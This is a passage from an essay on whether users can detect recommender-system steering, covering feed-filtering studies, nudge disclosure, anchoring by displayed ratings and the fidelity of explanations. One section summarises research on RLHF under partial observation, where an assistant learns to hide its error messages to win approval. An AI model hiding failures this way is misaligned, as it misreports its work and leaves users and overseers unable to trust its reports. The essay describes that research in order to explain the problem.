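Even that general knowledge was uncommon in the best-known study of the question. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and income. All but one used Facebook every day. They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, then asked whether it would appear in that person's feed.

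Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5 per cent) believed that their feed showed everything their friends posted. They knew they missed some stories, but thought this was because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. One said a missed story would still be there if she wanted to go back to it.

The other fifteen knew that Facebook filtered the feed. Three had heard about it from other people or from the news. Most of the rest had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and some had reasoned from the size of their network that the feed couldn't be showing them everything. Both methods require some idea of what is missing. A Facebook user in 2015 knew who her friends were and could wonder why she never heard from one of them. X's ranked feed includes posts by strangers, picked from the whole network, and a user has no such list to compare them with. But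 posts from people she never followed are themselves a sign that X is choosing what she sees.

Eslami and colleagues then used FeedVis, a program they had built, to show participants what Facebook had left out. One column listed everything the person's friends had posted in the past week or less, and another listed the stories that had reached the feed. A second view grouped friends by whether Facebook showed their posts rarely (up to 10 per cent), about half the time, or almost always.

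People who had not known about the filter were surprised and angry, especially when it had hidden posts from close friends and relatives. Some had assumed that a friend had chosen to exclude them, and the study's title comes from a participant who had taken a friend's absence to mean that the two weren't close. Because they hadn't noticed the filter, some people not only missed posts but also blamed themselves or their friends for a decision that Facebook's software had made.

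Participants could move friends and stories between the shown and hidden groups. Their anger often faded once they understood who and what was missing, and by the end of the session most were satisfied with what the feed contained.

The 62.5 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many people are unaware today. The sample was small and local, just over half the participants worked or studied at one university, and there has since been a decade of news coverage about algorithms. The account of how people find out and what they believe when they haven't is probably less out of date.

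### From noticing to explaining

Once people know that software chooses for them, they start to guess how. Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020), in *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, interviewed ten regular Netflix users aged 19 to 31 in the summer of 2019. Participants thought aloud while looking for a comedy on their own accounts. They then imagined that the film had disappointed them, tried to tell Netflix so, and drew a picture of how they thought the system worked.

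All ten participants had the same basic outline of Netflix's recommender in mind, though their drawings included flow charts, a house full of databases and a monster with a film at the end of every tentacle. They thought Netflix collects data about the viewer, builds a profile from it, compares the profile with those of other viewers or compares films with one another, and produces recommendations. This is a reasonable outline of a recommender, and even participants with little technical knowledge arrived at it.

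The ten participants were guessing at the details of how Netflix chose its recommendations. One woman believed that it used what her friends had liked on Facebook. Several assumed that it worked like Amazon, which shows shoppers what other buyers of an item also bought, although Netflix presents its choices differently. Netflix also showed a percentage beside each title to indicate how well it matched the viewer, but none of the ten, including a computer scientist who worked on decision-support systems, was sure what was being matched with what.

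Nearly all of them distrusted the recommendations, often because they suspected Netflix of promoting its own productions. One wondered whether record companies with music on the soundtracks had a say. These suspicions are sensible because Netflix has something to sell, but viewers can't confirm them from what they see on screen. Netflix may show a viewer many of its own productions because it favours them, because its catalogue contains a lot of them or because the viewer watched several last month. Distrustful viewers can also overlook problems that the service could be causing. The woman with the Facebook theory blamed her long searches for films on her own indecision, although she said that she was very decisive in the supermarket.

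Ngo and colleagues chose participants to cover a range of ideas, so the study doesn't estimate how common each idea is. Its results resemble those of *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, an earlier interview study of 40 Facebook users that collected ten "folk theories" of how the feed worked.

People act on such theories. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they thought the system favoured commercial words. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures, but the feed showed the pictures often because they were popular. Neither group had a way to check its theory. The users who blocked new mothers would have seen fewer baby pictures afterwards, which would have seemed to confirm theirs.

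### Scoring detection

These studies record what people believe, and a belief can be right by luck. Everyone in the Facebook study had a filtered feed, so a person who suspects every website of filtering would have counted as aware. To measure whether people can detect steering, a researcher has to include cases where there is none.

Suppose that a researcher shows a user 100 screens with a certain steering device, such as a pre-ticked box, and 100 similar screens without it. The user flags the ones that she thinks are steering her. She flags 40 per cent of the steered screens, which are her hits, and 30 per cent of the unsteered ones, which are her false alarms. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

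d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and negative for proportions below 50 per cent. In the example, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 0.27.

The formula comes from a simple model. Each screen arouses some suspicion, which varies along a bell curve, and steered screens arouse more on average. The user flags a screen whenever her suspicion passes a threshold t. If the average for steered screens is d′ standard deviations higher than for unsteered ones, then z(hit rate) = d′ − t and z(false-alarm rate) = −t. Subtracting the second from the first removes t and leaves d′, which measures how well she tells the two kinds of screen apart, however trusting or suspicious she is.

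A user who saw one steered and one unsteered screen side by side would pick the steered one about 58 per cent of the time at a d′ of 0.27, compared with 50 per cent at a d′ of 0, which is guessing.

| Invented user | Flags steered screens | Flags unsteered screens | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |
| After a general warning | 80% | 72% | 0.26 |
| After useful training | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |

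The second row shows why hit rates alone can mislead. With the warning, she catches twice as many of the steered screens, but she now also flags nearly three-quarters of the harmless ones and is no better at telling the two apart. The training in the third row doesn't change her hit rate, but it makes her flags far more likely to be correct.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common steering is. If 100 of every 1,000 screens carry the device, the untrained user flags 40 of those and 270 of the others. That makes 13 per cent of her flags correct, compared with 10 per cent if she had flagged screens at random.

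With 50 screens of each kind, the 95 per cent margin of error around 0.27 is about half a unit either way, so the true figure could easily be zero. The researcher would need about 175 screens of each kind to rule out guessing, and few people would sit through that many. Pooling results from many users solves this problem for a study, but it doesn't tell an individual user how good she is.

Finding unsteered screens is harder because, as Jesse and Jannach argue, no arrangement is neutral. A researcher can remove a pre-ticked box without changing the rest of the page, but a list always has an order. The best available comparison is between two orders, such as ranked and chronological. A user who can tell them apart has recognised that one is ranked, without learning what the ranking favours.

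### Whether noticing weakens a nudge

Bovens supports his claim that nudges work best in the dark with an example. People who buy a new car often add an expensive radio, but if the dealer has none that day, they wouldn't consider spending that much on one the next. When somebody points this out, they try to be consistent. Some decide against the radio in the showroom, while others conclude that they may as well buy it the next day.

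Hansen and Jespersen answer that many nudges still work when people notice them, and that some work only if they are noticed. The picture of a fly in a urinal, which gives men something to aim at, has no effect unless they see it. In their view, noticing undermines a nudge mainly when the person rejects its purpose. They imagine a reader of *Spiked*, a libertarian website that had declared "war on nudge", who recognises the fly and aims at the wall. If they are right, noticing gives people some protection from steering they object to, but only when they are choosing deliberately and still have time to refuse.

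The limited experimental evidence supports Hansen and Jespersen. Mills cites several studies in which nudges still worked after the researchers disclosed them. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of this research, distinguishes between disclosing the general use of nudges and disclosing a particular nudge at the moment of choice. It concludes that methodological problems limit what anyone can infer from the results so far.

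Such results can easily mislead. Suppose an airline that sells travel insurance randomly assigns customers to three versions of its booking page.

| Version of the page | Customers who buy insurance |
|---|---|
| Empty box | 20% |
| Pre-ticked box | 50% |
| Pre-ticked box with a note explaining why | 44% |

The pre-ticked box adds 30 percentage points and the note reduces that by six, so four-fifths of the effect seems to survive disclosure. Researchers need the first group to work this out, because without it, 44 per cent might be the share of customers who would buy anyway. Even with all three groups, the average can hide differences between customers. It would also fall by six points if only a fifth of customers read the note and the box had no effect on them but its full effect on everyone else. The researcher therefore has to find out who read the note, for example by asking afterwards.

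The wording of the note also matters. A note explaining that the airline ticked the box because medical care abroad is expensive also gives customers a reason to buy the insurance, and some may buy it for that reason.

A user can also resist a nudge without noticing it, as De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. For instance, a shopper who buys only what is on her list walks past the biscuit display whether or not she understands why it is there. This suggests that users who are poor at detecting nudges could protect themselves by deciding what they want before they open the app. This works better for shopping than for a feed, since few people could list the posts they hope to see.

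Most evidence on disclosure concerns fixed nudges. Mills wrote in 2022 that he knew of no study that had tested whether a hypernudge still works when people can see it. The closest evidence comes from a follow-up to the FeedVis interviews, in which Eslami and colleagues emailed their participants two to six months later. Most were about as satisfied with the feed as before. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. The follow-up relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. If the result holds, learning about the filter led people to give Facebook more of the behaviour from which it learns, which would count against the idea that awareness weakens a platform's influence.

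### How strong the nudges are to begin with

Failing to notice a nudge matters less if the nudge has little effect. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) doubts that the framing of a choice affects people as often as popular books suggest. He writes that researchers have to work hard to find a change of wording that reliably shifts decisions, and that some famous effects shrink with practice. For example, people tend to value a thing more once they own it, but this tendency is weaker in experienced traders.

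Koralus also cites "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias," a 2022 reanalysis by Maier and colleagues. Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that don't. Suppose 200 teams each test a nudge that does nothing. With the usual statistical threshold, about five will find a significant effect in the expected direction by chance. If only those five publish, journal readers will see five successes out of five. Researchers adjust for this bias by estimating how many disappointing results are missing and how far the average effect would fall if they were included. The estimate depends on assumptions about which results go unpublished.

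The same doubt applies to Jesse and Jannach's survey, in which most of the user studies found that at least one nudge worked. A study that tests several nudges is more likely to find an effect by chance, and is easier to publish if it does.

A small average effect wouldn't show that every nudge fails, because the average would combine defaults, which spare people any effort, with changes of wording, which may do nothing. Koralus has doubts about the evidence but still fears that AI systems could steer whole populations by nudging. These views are consistent if a platform can find the nudges that work and drop the others.

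Large platforms can measure effects too small for any one user to notice. A shop with ten million visitors can show half of them a new button. If 2 per cent of visitors buy something with the old button and 2.1 per cent with the new one, the shop records 100,000 purchases in one group and 105,000 in the other, a gap far too large to be chance. It can then keep the new button and test another. A shopper who sees the new button makes, on average, one extra purchase in every thousand visits and has no way to tell which purchase it was.

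## Judging the recommendations by their results

A user who can't tell when an interface is steering her may argue that she doesn't need to, because people have always relied on things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Patients choose surgeons without being able to follow an operation. Someone who searches online for a bakery's opening hours can check the answer by going there, without knowing how the search engine ranks pages. By the same reasoning, a viewer who has watched forty films that a streaming service picked for her, and enjoyed thirty, has already tested the service.

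This is the best case for users as judges. They want good films, and knowing how the ranking model works wouldn't make a dull film better. But it leaves out how we know that a medicine works. Most colds clear up by themselves, so patients who took sugar pills would often say the pills worked. Researchers therefore compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a sugar pill, without telling them which they got.

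People can judge a system well by its results when the results appear soon, they can test it many times, they have something to compare it with, and it doesn't influence their verdict. Recommender systems often give quick results and many chances to test them, but they seldom offer a comparison, and many display a score that affects the user's verdict.

### Quick results and many repetitions

Users can judge a film recommendation within two hours, and they can judge hundreds of smaller recommendations a day in a feed. Few patients ever have that many chances to judge a doctor's advice.

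Even so, a fair test of a film service takes longer than most people would guess. Suppose a viewer's ratings typically vary by about one star around their average, and one service's films are on average 0.6 stars better for her than another's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, she would have to watch about 44 films from each service. At two films a week, those 88 films would take 44 weeks, and both services will probably have retrained their models by then. If the true difference were 0.3 stars, she would need about 175 films from each.

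A user sees posts in a feed quickly enough to judge the recommendations by their results, but the only result she can judge right away is how much each post appeals to her. If an hour of posts disrupts her sleep or misleads her about an election, the effect shows up later, when she can't trace it to any one post.

People also tend to judge recommendations before there is any result. In *Item familiarity as a possible confounding factor in user-centric recommender systems evaluation*, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac asked paid online participants to rate at least 15 films they had seen from a list. The researchers had made up about one in five of the films on that list to catch careless participants. Each participant then rated ten recommendations from one of five methods, with plot summaries and trailers to help with unfamiliar titles. Of 175 people, 96 passed the checks and finished.

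Of the methods tested, participants thought a list of the most popular films, the same for everyone, best matched their taste. They also found its reasoning "mostly obvious". On stored ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, the personalised methods had all predicted people's choices more accurately than the popularity list. Participants gave lower ratings to films they didn't know, although the methods that suggested more of these had picked films with higher average ratings on MovieLens. Participants tended to think a list matched their taste better when they knew a larger share of its films (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

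The study had about 20 people per method, too few to establish that familiarity caused the approval. Popular films may simply be good, and people may rate a film cautiously when they have seen only the trailer. Still, people who rate a film they haven't watched are predicting whether they will like it. A user who scrolls through a list of titles she recognises and thinks "this service knows me" hasn't yet tested its recommendations.

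*Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) separates an algorithm's actual quality from the quality users perceive, because users may not notice a real improvement. In the paper's four field trials and two experiments, changes to a system affected users' satisfaction largely through how good or varied the recommendations seemed. People who browsed less also tended to think the system was more effective, presumably because they had found something to watch.

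### The items nobody showed her

Suppose the viewer avoids this mistake. She watches all ten recommended films to the end and gives each 4 stars out of 5. She concludes that the service is good, and she is right about those ten films.

The catalogue also had ten films that she never saw on the screen. She would have given six of them 5 stars and the other four 4 stars, an average of 4.6.

| | Ratings | Average | Can she know it? |
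|---|---|---|---|
| Films the service showed | ten 4s | 4.0 | Yes, after watching |
| Films it left out | six 5s and four 4s | 4.6 | No |

The films the service recommended averaged 4.0 stars from her, 0.6 less than the 4.6 she would have given the better films it left out. She can't discover this difference from her ratings, because they cover only the recommended films. Even a thousand of those ratings would only give her a more precise estimate of the 4.0 average. Her ratings also can't show why the service left the better films out.

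The missing items could also have been worse. If they would have averaged 3.2, the service steered her away from worse items, and she can't see that either. Her satisfaction is evidence that the recommendations meet some minimum standard, such as being better than no film at all, but not that the service chose well from what it had.

A platform can learn more about the effects of its recommendations than a user who sees only one list, because it can run experiments. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on MovieLens in which researchers randomly varied which films the site recommended to each person. They also asked people what they expected of films they hadn't yet watched. With both kinds of data, researchers can separate the effect of seeing a film listed from the effect of learning something about it.

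### Looking good and being good

The missing information leaves the user ignorant, and it does more harm if the system learns from her judgments, because the system may then learn to exploit what she can't see.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works this out for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's approval. A person compares pairs of results and picks the one they prefer. A program learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to produce whatever the program scores highly. The paper assumes that the person sees only part of what happened, guesses the rest and prefers the result that seems better given that guess.

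In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log shows nothing about a program, the user doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, she finds the log acceptable, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Facebook users were similarly trusting when they assumed that a friend's absence from their feed was the friend's own choice. Lang and colleagues mention recommender systems as a related case because users' feedback can't depend on items they weren't shown.

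The general result follows from a short equation. For any way of behaving, averaged over many occasions:

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate covers the occasions when the person thinks too well of the result, and the underestimate covers those when she thinks too poorly of it. When the behaviour that wins the most approval differs from the behaviour that is best for her, the first looks better but is worse. By the equation, it must then have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a system looks better and people overestimate it more. They call it "overjustification" when people underestimate the system less but the actual result is worse because the system used resources to make a good impression. Neither term implies that the system intends to deceive.

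An invented film service shows both. Its users give their approval before they watch.

| What the service offers | How good it is | How good it looks | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best films, mostly unfamiliar | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Familiar hits labelled "98% match" | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The best films, with long trailers users must sit through | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |

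A service that learns from approval will offer the familiar hits, because they look best to users even though they are the worst option. Compared with the best films, the hits show deceptive inflation, because the label makes users expect too much. They also show overjustification, because users no longer underestimate what they get but get something worse. If a regulator banned the label and the hits then looked like the 4.0-star films they are, the service would switch to the trailers. Users would then judge what they get accurately, but the tedium of the trailers would make their experience 0.3 stars worse.

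More suspicion doesn't necessarily help. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant's ordinary log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If a user doubts that an empty log means success, she rewards the assistant for printing a long log she would rather not read. The problem disappears if the user knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because she can then account for everything she doesn't see, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

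The theorem assumes unlimited feedback from a person whose preferences stay fixed, and a screen that always shows the same thing after the same events. It doesn't apply directly to most recommenders, which learn from clicks and viewing time rather than from such comparisons, but the equation still holds. Whenever a platform selects for what users approve of, it can gain by improving the films or by improving users' impression of them, and it can't tell from their approval which it has done.

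A platform could try to correct for what its users don't see. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small simulated cases. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them, where the ordinary method had failed, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation looked the same to the person whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so her feedback couldn't show that she minded. The designer also has to know what people believe about the parts they can't see. A film service, for example, would have to know what its users think it left out.

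### When the displayed score moves the verdict

Many services show a predicted rating beside each item, sometimes next to the stars users click to rate it themselves. Researchers have tested whether seeing the prediction affects the ratings users give.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. Without a prediction on the screen, people largely repeated their old ratings. Their new ratings tended to rise when the screen showed a "prediction" one point above the old rating, and to fall when it showed one a point below. Users could detect systems that manipulated the predictions, which gives them some protection, but a user who distrusts the scores in general still has to work out how much each one has influenced her rating.

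Those participants were remembering films, and a vague memory is easy to influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, asked people to rate things they had just experienced. In two laboratory experiments, participants rated a television programme straight after watching it, and in a third they rated a series of jokes. The ratings moved towards the system's prediction, roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it.

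Psychologists call this pull anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The effect of the number on the television screen, though, depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they seem to have treated the number partly as evidence. That makes sense before watching a programme, but afterwards a viewer knows more about her own enjoyment than any system does.

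The same four researchers later measured the effect with a working recommender and tried to remove it by changing how predictions were displayed. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), participants first rated some jokes, and the system used these ratings to predict how they would rate others. It displayed the true prediction for some jokes and secretly added or subtracted a star for others. The researchers tested seven display designs, including exact numbers, stars, bars and a binary verdict.

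| Display | Difference in users' ratings when the prediction was one star too high rather than one star too low |
|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.80 stars |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars and number | 0.60 |
| Exact bar | 0.49 |
| Vague bar | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

The two false predictions were two stars apart, so people's own ratings differed by between 22 and 40 per cent of that gap. No display removed the effect. When jokes were shown without a prediction, users' average rating was within 0.01 stars of the system's average prediction, so the system's predictions weren't generally too high or too low.

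In a second study, Adomavicius and colleagues varied the format of people's answers. The display influenced answers most when both had the same format, for example when people saw a number and answered with a number. Using a different format for the answer weakened the effect by about 0.2 stars but didn't remove it.

These results also undermine the usual check on a recommender's accuracy, which compares its predictions with the ratings users give later. Suppose a user privately thinks a film is worth 2 stars, the service displays a prediction of 4, and seeing it moves her rating 40 per cent of the way towards 4. She enters 2.8, so the service records an error of 1.2 stars when the true error was 2. If it displays predictions for every item, its measured error falls by 40 per cent even though its predictions are no better. The service also uses her 2.8 rating to decide which film to recommend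 next.

People might take more care when spending money than when clicking a star rating, so the team also tested purchases. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments on buying songs, with 169 college students in all, according to an article on The Lowdown Blog (2018). In the first, students listened to songs and named the price they would pay for each. Some songs carried a rating of one to five stars, which the students believed the system had calculated from their own past preferences. The researchers had assigned the stars at random.

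Each extra star raised the price students would pay by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Carlson School, the business school where two of the researchers worked. A student who would pay a dollar for a two-star song would pay roughly 30 to 50 cents more if it had five stars. The students could play samples whenever they liked, so they had direct evidence of whether they enjoyed the music. The Lowdown Blog article describes a change from "Do I like this?" to "Should I like this?"

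These experiments used television programmes, jokes and songs, and several had students as participants. The researchers recorded what people reported within minutes. The experiments don't show whether a high score makes people enjoy a song more or only report that they do. If the enjoyment is real, the score has arguably benefited the listener. That still wouldn't show that the recommender can find good songs, because random star ratings would have worked as well.

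### Which results a user can trust

Economists distinguish search products, whose qualities buyers can check before purchase, from experience products, whose quality is hard to judge until afterwards. Knijnenburg and colleagues note that people rely more on recommendations for experience products. People therefore rely on the system most when they can't check its suggestions beforehand. Economists also describe credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after purchase. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether the repair was necessary.

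| Recommendation | What she learns soon | What she learns late or never |
|---|---|---|
| A film | Whether she enjoyed it | Whether she would have enjoyed another more |
| A kettle | Price, size, how fast it boils | How long it lasts, whether the shop hid a cheaper one |
| A news story | Whether it held her interest | Whether it was true, what the feed left out |
| Health advice | Whether she feels better | Whether the advice was the reason, what it does over decades |
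| A partner | Whether the evening was pleasant | Whether they will suit each other, who else there was |

Film recommendations are the easiest for a user to judge. Her enjoyment is most of what she wanted, she can watch another film next week, and a bad choice wastes an evening. The main risks are that the displayed score may sway her opinion and that she can't compare the film with those she never saw.

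She gets fewer chances to judge recommendations for kettles, but she can compare kettles more reliably. She can look up the same model in another shop, and its price and capacity don't depend on her mood. She can't test how long a kettle will last before buying it, and few people buy enough kettles to learn which shop recommends durable ones.

News recommendations are harder for a user to judge, even though she sees them all day. A false story can be as absorbing as a true one, so she can enjoy a thousand stories without learning whether they are accurate. To check, she has to consult someone who doesn't depend on the feed. Omissions are even harder to detect, since she has no reason to look up an event she hasn't heard of.

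Health advice meets almost none of the conditions for judging a recommendation by its results. Someone who takes a supplement when she feels at her worst will usually feel better soon, with or without it. If the advice concerns her heart, the result may take thirty years to appear and come only once. She can judge whether an app's exercise plan is pleasant, but finding out whether it prevents disease requires trials with thousands of people.

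First dates are a poor guide to how a long relationship will turn out. A user can judge her first dates well, and a dating app can learn from her ratings of them. But few people try enough long relationships to compare apps, and living with someone also changes what a person wants.

### Improving the test

A user can correct some of this herself, most easily by rating a film as soon as it ends, before looking at the service's score, and keeping her ratings somewhere the service doesn't display its own. If she has already seen the score, she can write a sentence instead of giving stars, since the displayed score influenced people less when they answered in a different format.

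For every few recommended films, she could also watch one suggested by a friend, a critic or a library catalogue. This works better if someone else mixes the titles and doesn't tell her where each came from. If she rates the outside films 4.4 on average over a few dozen evenings and the recommended ones 4.0, she has good reason to think the service is missing films she would like. If the outside films average 3.5, the service's choices were better than those from the other sources, but a better list may still exist. Picking titles at random from the catalogue is a weaker test, because even a mediocre recommender should do better than chance.

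Checking a second source is quicker when a single comparison can expose a problem. Another shop's price for the same kettle takes a minute to find, and a newspaper's front page may carry a story that a user's feed never showed. Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two film services that both favour popular titles will recommend many of the same films. For health advice, the second source should draw on controlled trials, since another app with satisfied users would have the same weakness as the first.

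## Checking the explanations

A blind comparison of film sources takes a user weeks. Reading an explanation could be a quicker check, because it gives her the reason for a recommendation. Streaming services put lines such as "Because you watched…" above a row of films. TikTok has a "Why this video?" option in its share menu, and Meta has a similar one for adverts, according to Social Media Today.

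In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to judge explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in scenarios described to them. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, though many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Those who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. However, an explanation can satisfy users and still be false, since its truth depends on how the platform produced it.

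### Four ways to produce an explanation

The simplest recommenders produce an explanation as a by-product. One kind finds people whose past choices overlap with the user's and recommends what they chose. To measure the overlap, it can divide the number of items both people chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Two viewers who have each seen ten films, five of them the same, share 5 films out of 15, an overlap of one-third. Another kind learns which features a user likes, such as an actor or a genre, and recommends items that have them. "People similar to you often choose this" and "this has an actor you like" describe these calculations directly, so they are true if the software works as written. But they are brief, so the user doesn't learn who the similar people are or how many of them disliked the film.

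Matrix factorisation and neural networks usually recommend better than simple methods, but nobody can put their latent factors into words. In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020) therefore took explanations from simple recommenders. They had two complex models choose films from a catalogue of 3,878, then ran each chosen film through six simple recommenders. If a simple recommender also scored the film highly enough, they treated its explanation as applicable. Only this agreement links the explanation to the recommendation. The complex model may have picked the film for a different reason, and Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations don't reflect the complex model's calculation.

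With six simple recommenders, at least one will often agree with the complex model by chance. Suppose each recommends 20 per cent of films, independently of the others and of the complex model. The chance that none of the six recommends a given film is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, so 74 per cent of films would get an explanation by coincidence. Real recommenders learn from much the same ratings, so their agreement is partly meaningful, but the user can't tell when it is.

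Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely an explanation matches what produced the recommendation. Shmaryahu and colleagues mention an earlier method whose designers defined "model fidelity" as the share of recommendations the method could explain. By that definition, a method could score 100 per cent even if all its explanations gave the wrong cause.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened otherwise, such as "without this click, you would not see this video". To produce one honestly, the platform reruns the ranking without the click and checks whether the video drops out. This ties the explanation to the cause, even if the model is too complex to describe. It takes a lot of computing because the platform has to repeat the ranking for each click it tests.

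Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. Suppose a user has watched videos about bread, pasta and cake, which add 4, 4 and 1 points to the score of a new cookery video. The score a video needs to appear depends on which other items could be shown that day.

| Removed from her history | Score | Appears if it needs 5 | Appears if it needs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Bread | 5 | Yes | No |
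| Pasta | 5 | Yes | No |
| Cake | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Bread and pasta | 1 | No | No |

When the new video needs 6 points, "without the bread video, you would not see this" is true, and so is the same sentence about pasta. The platform can show either explanation. When the new video needs 5 points, neither sentence is true, although bread and pasta contribute as much as before. The new video stays in the feed until she removes at least two of the three.

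The newest method is to have a language model write the explanations. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, used one to write a separate explanation for each user and product, based on the user's stated preferences and the product's recorded attributes. Language models can make up plausible claims, so the researchers had people and another language model check the explanations against the facts. That check can catch an invented fact about a hotel, but it can't establish that the fact moved the hotel up the list. To explain the ranking, the language model would need the ranking calculation in a form it could describe. Similarly, a chatbot's account of its own reasons may not reflect how it produced its answer.

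### Informing and persuading

The usual list of aims for explanations comes from the computer scientists Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, who distinguish seven, as Halimeh and colleagues recount.

| Aim | The explanation succeeds if the user… |
|---|---|
| Transparency | understands why the system recommended the item |
| Scrutability | can correct what the system assumes about her |
| Trust | has more confidence in the system |
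| Persuasiveness | tries or buys the item |
| Effectiveness | chooses things that suit her |
| Efficiency | decides faster |
| Satisfaction | finds the system pleasant to use |

These aims can conflict. A service might describe a film as "by a director you like, with a slow first hour". The warning about the first hour helps an impatient viewer avoid a film she would have disliked, but the service loses a viewing. *Explaining recommendations* (Tintarev, 2009) would count this as a success, because it defines an effective explanation as one that helps people find items they still like after trying them and discard those they wouldn't. An effective explanation should therefore sometimes put the user off, which a purely persuasive one would never do.

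Trust is also an ambiguous aim for explanations. Shmaryahu and colleagues suggest that a reasonable explanation can preserve a user's trust when she dislikes a recommendation. If the explanation is true, she learns that the system made an understandable mistake. But if a second model that happened to recommend the same item supplied the explanation, she excuses the system for a reason that may have played no part in its choice.

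Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a way to measure the difference between informing and persuading in 2005. A person rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again:

overselling = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

If an explanation leads a viewer to expect a 4.5-star film and the viewer rates it 3.0 after watching, the explanation oversold the film by 1.5 stars. A negative gap means it undersold the film. The individual gaps matter as well as the average, because overselling one film by 1.5 stars and underselling the next by 1.5 gives an average of zero, even though the viewer wasn't helped to judge either film.

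A user can keep this record herself, but her choice of films will distort it. Suppose she would rate every film 3.5 stars, and the explanations lead her to expect 4.5 for half of them and 2.5 for the rest. Her expectations are correct on average, but if she watches only the films she expects to like, her record will show the explanations overrating each one by a full star. To avoid this, she would also have to watch some of the films that the explanations made her expect to dislike.

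The first rating can also pull the second towards it, as displayed predictions do, so the measured gap may be smaller than the true one. The measure also concerns only the item, so an explanation could predict her enjoyment of the film perfectly and still be wrong about why the system recommended it.

### The truth and the whole truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from formal logic to describe how an explanation can fail to match the cause. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of what the system does the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

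Suppose a feed shows a woman a bread video because she watches baking videos, follows the baker and lives where the video is popular. The explanation "You watch baking videos" is sound but incomplete. If the platform adds "you commented on similar videos" but she has never commented on anything, the explanation becomes longer and less sound.

Kulesza and colleagues tested both qualities on a music recommender they had built. Each of 17 participants named five artists. Out of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, the software found the 15 whose listening overlapped most with that list and added artists they listened to. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo that ends in a prediction of whether the person will like the song.

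Participants listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper. The soundest sheets described the 100 trees. One, for Nirvana's "Breed", gave the number of trees that had predicted the participant would like the song (93) and showed four as examples. For the less sound sheets, the researchers trained either a single tree to imitate the predictions of the 100 or a tree with just one question. A model trained to imitate another is more closely linked to it than one that happens to agree with it, but it can still reach the same predictions in a different way. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many of the similar listeners the sheets showed and whether participants got an overview of the whole process.

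| Soundness | Completeness | People | Understanding of the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly near the bottom |
| High | Low | 4 | Among the worst |

Only people with the fullest explanations could describe how the software chose songs, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. The best score was just 8.4 out of 10. Every participant assumed at some point that the software used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one sheet listed everything it used.

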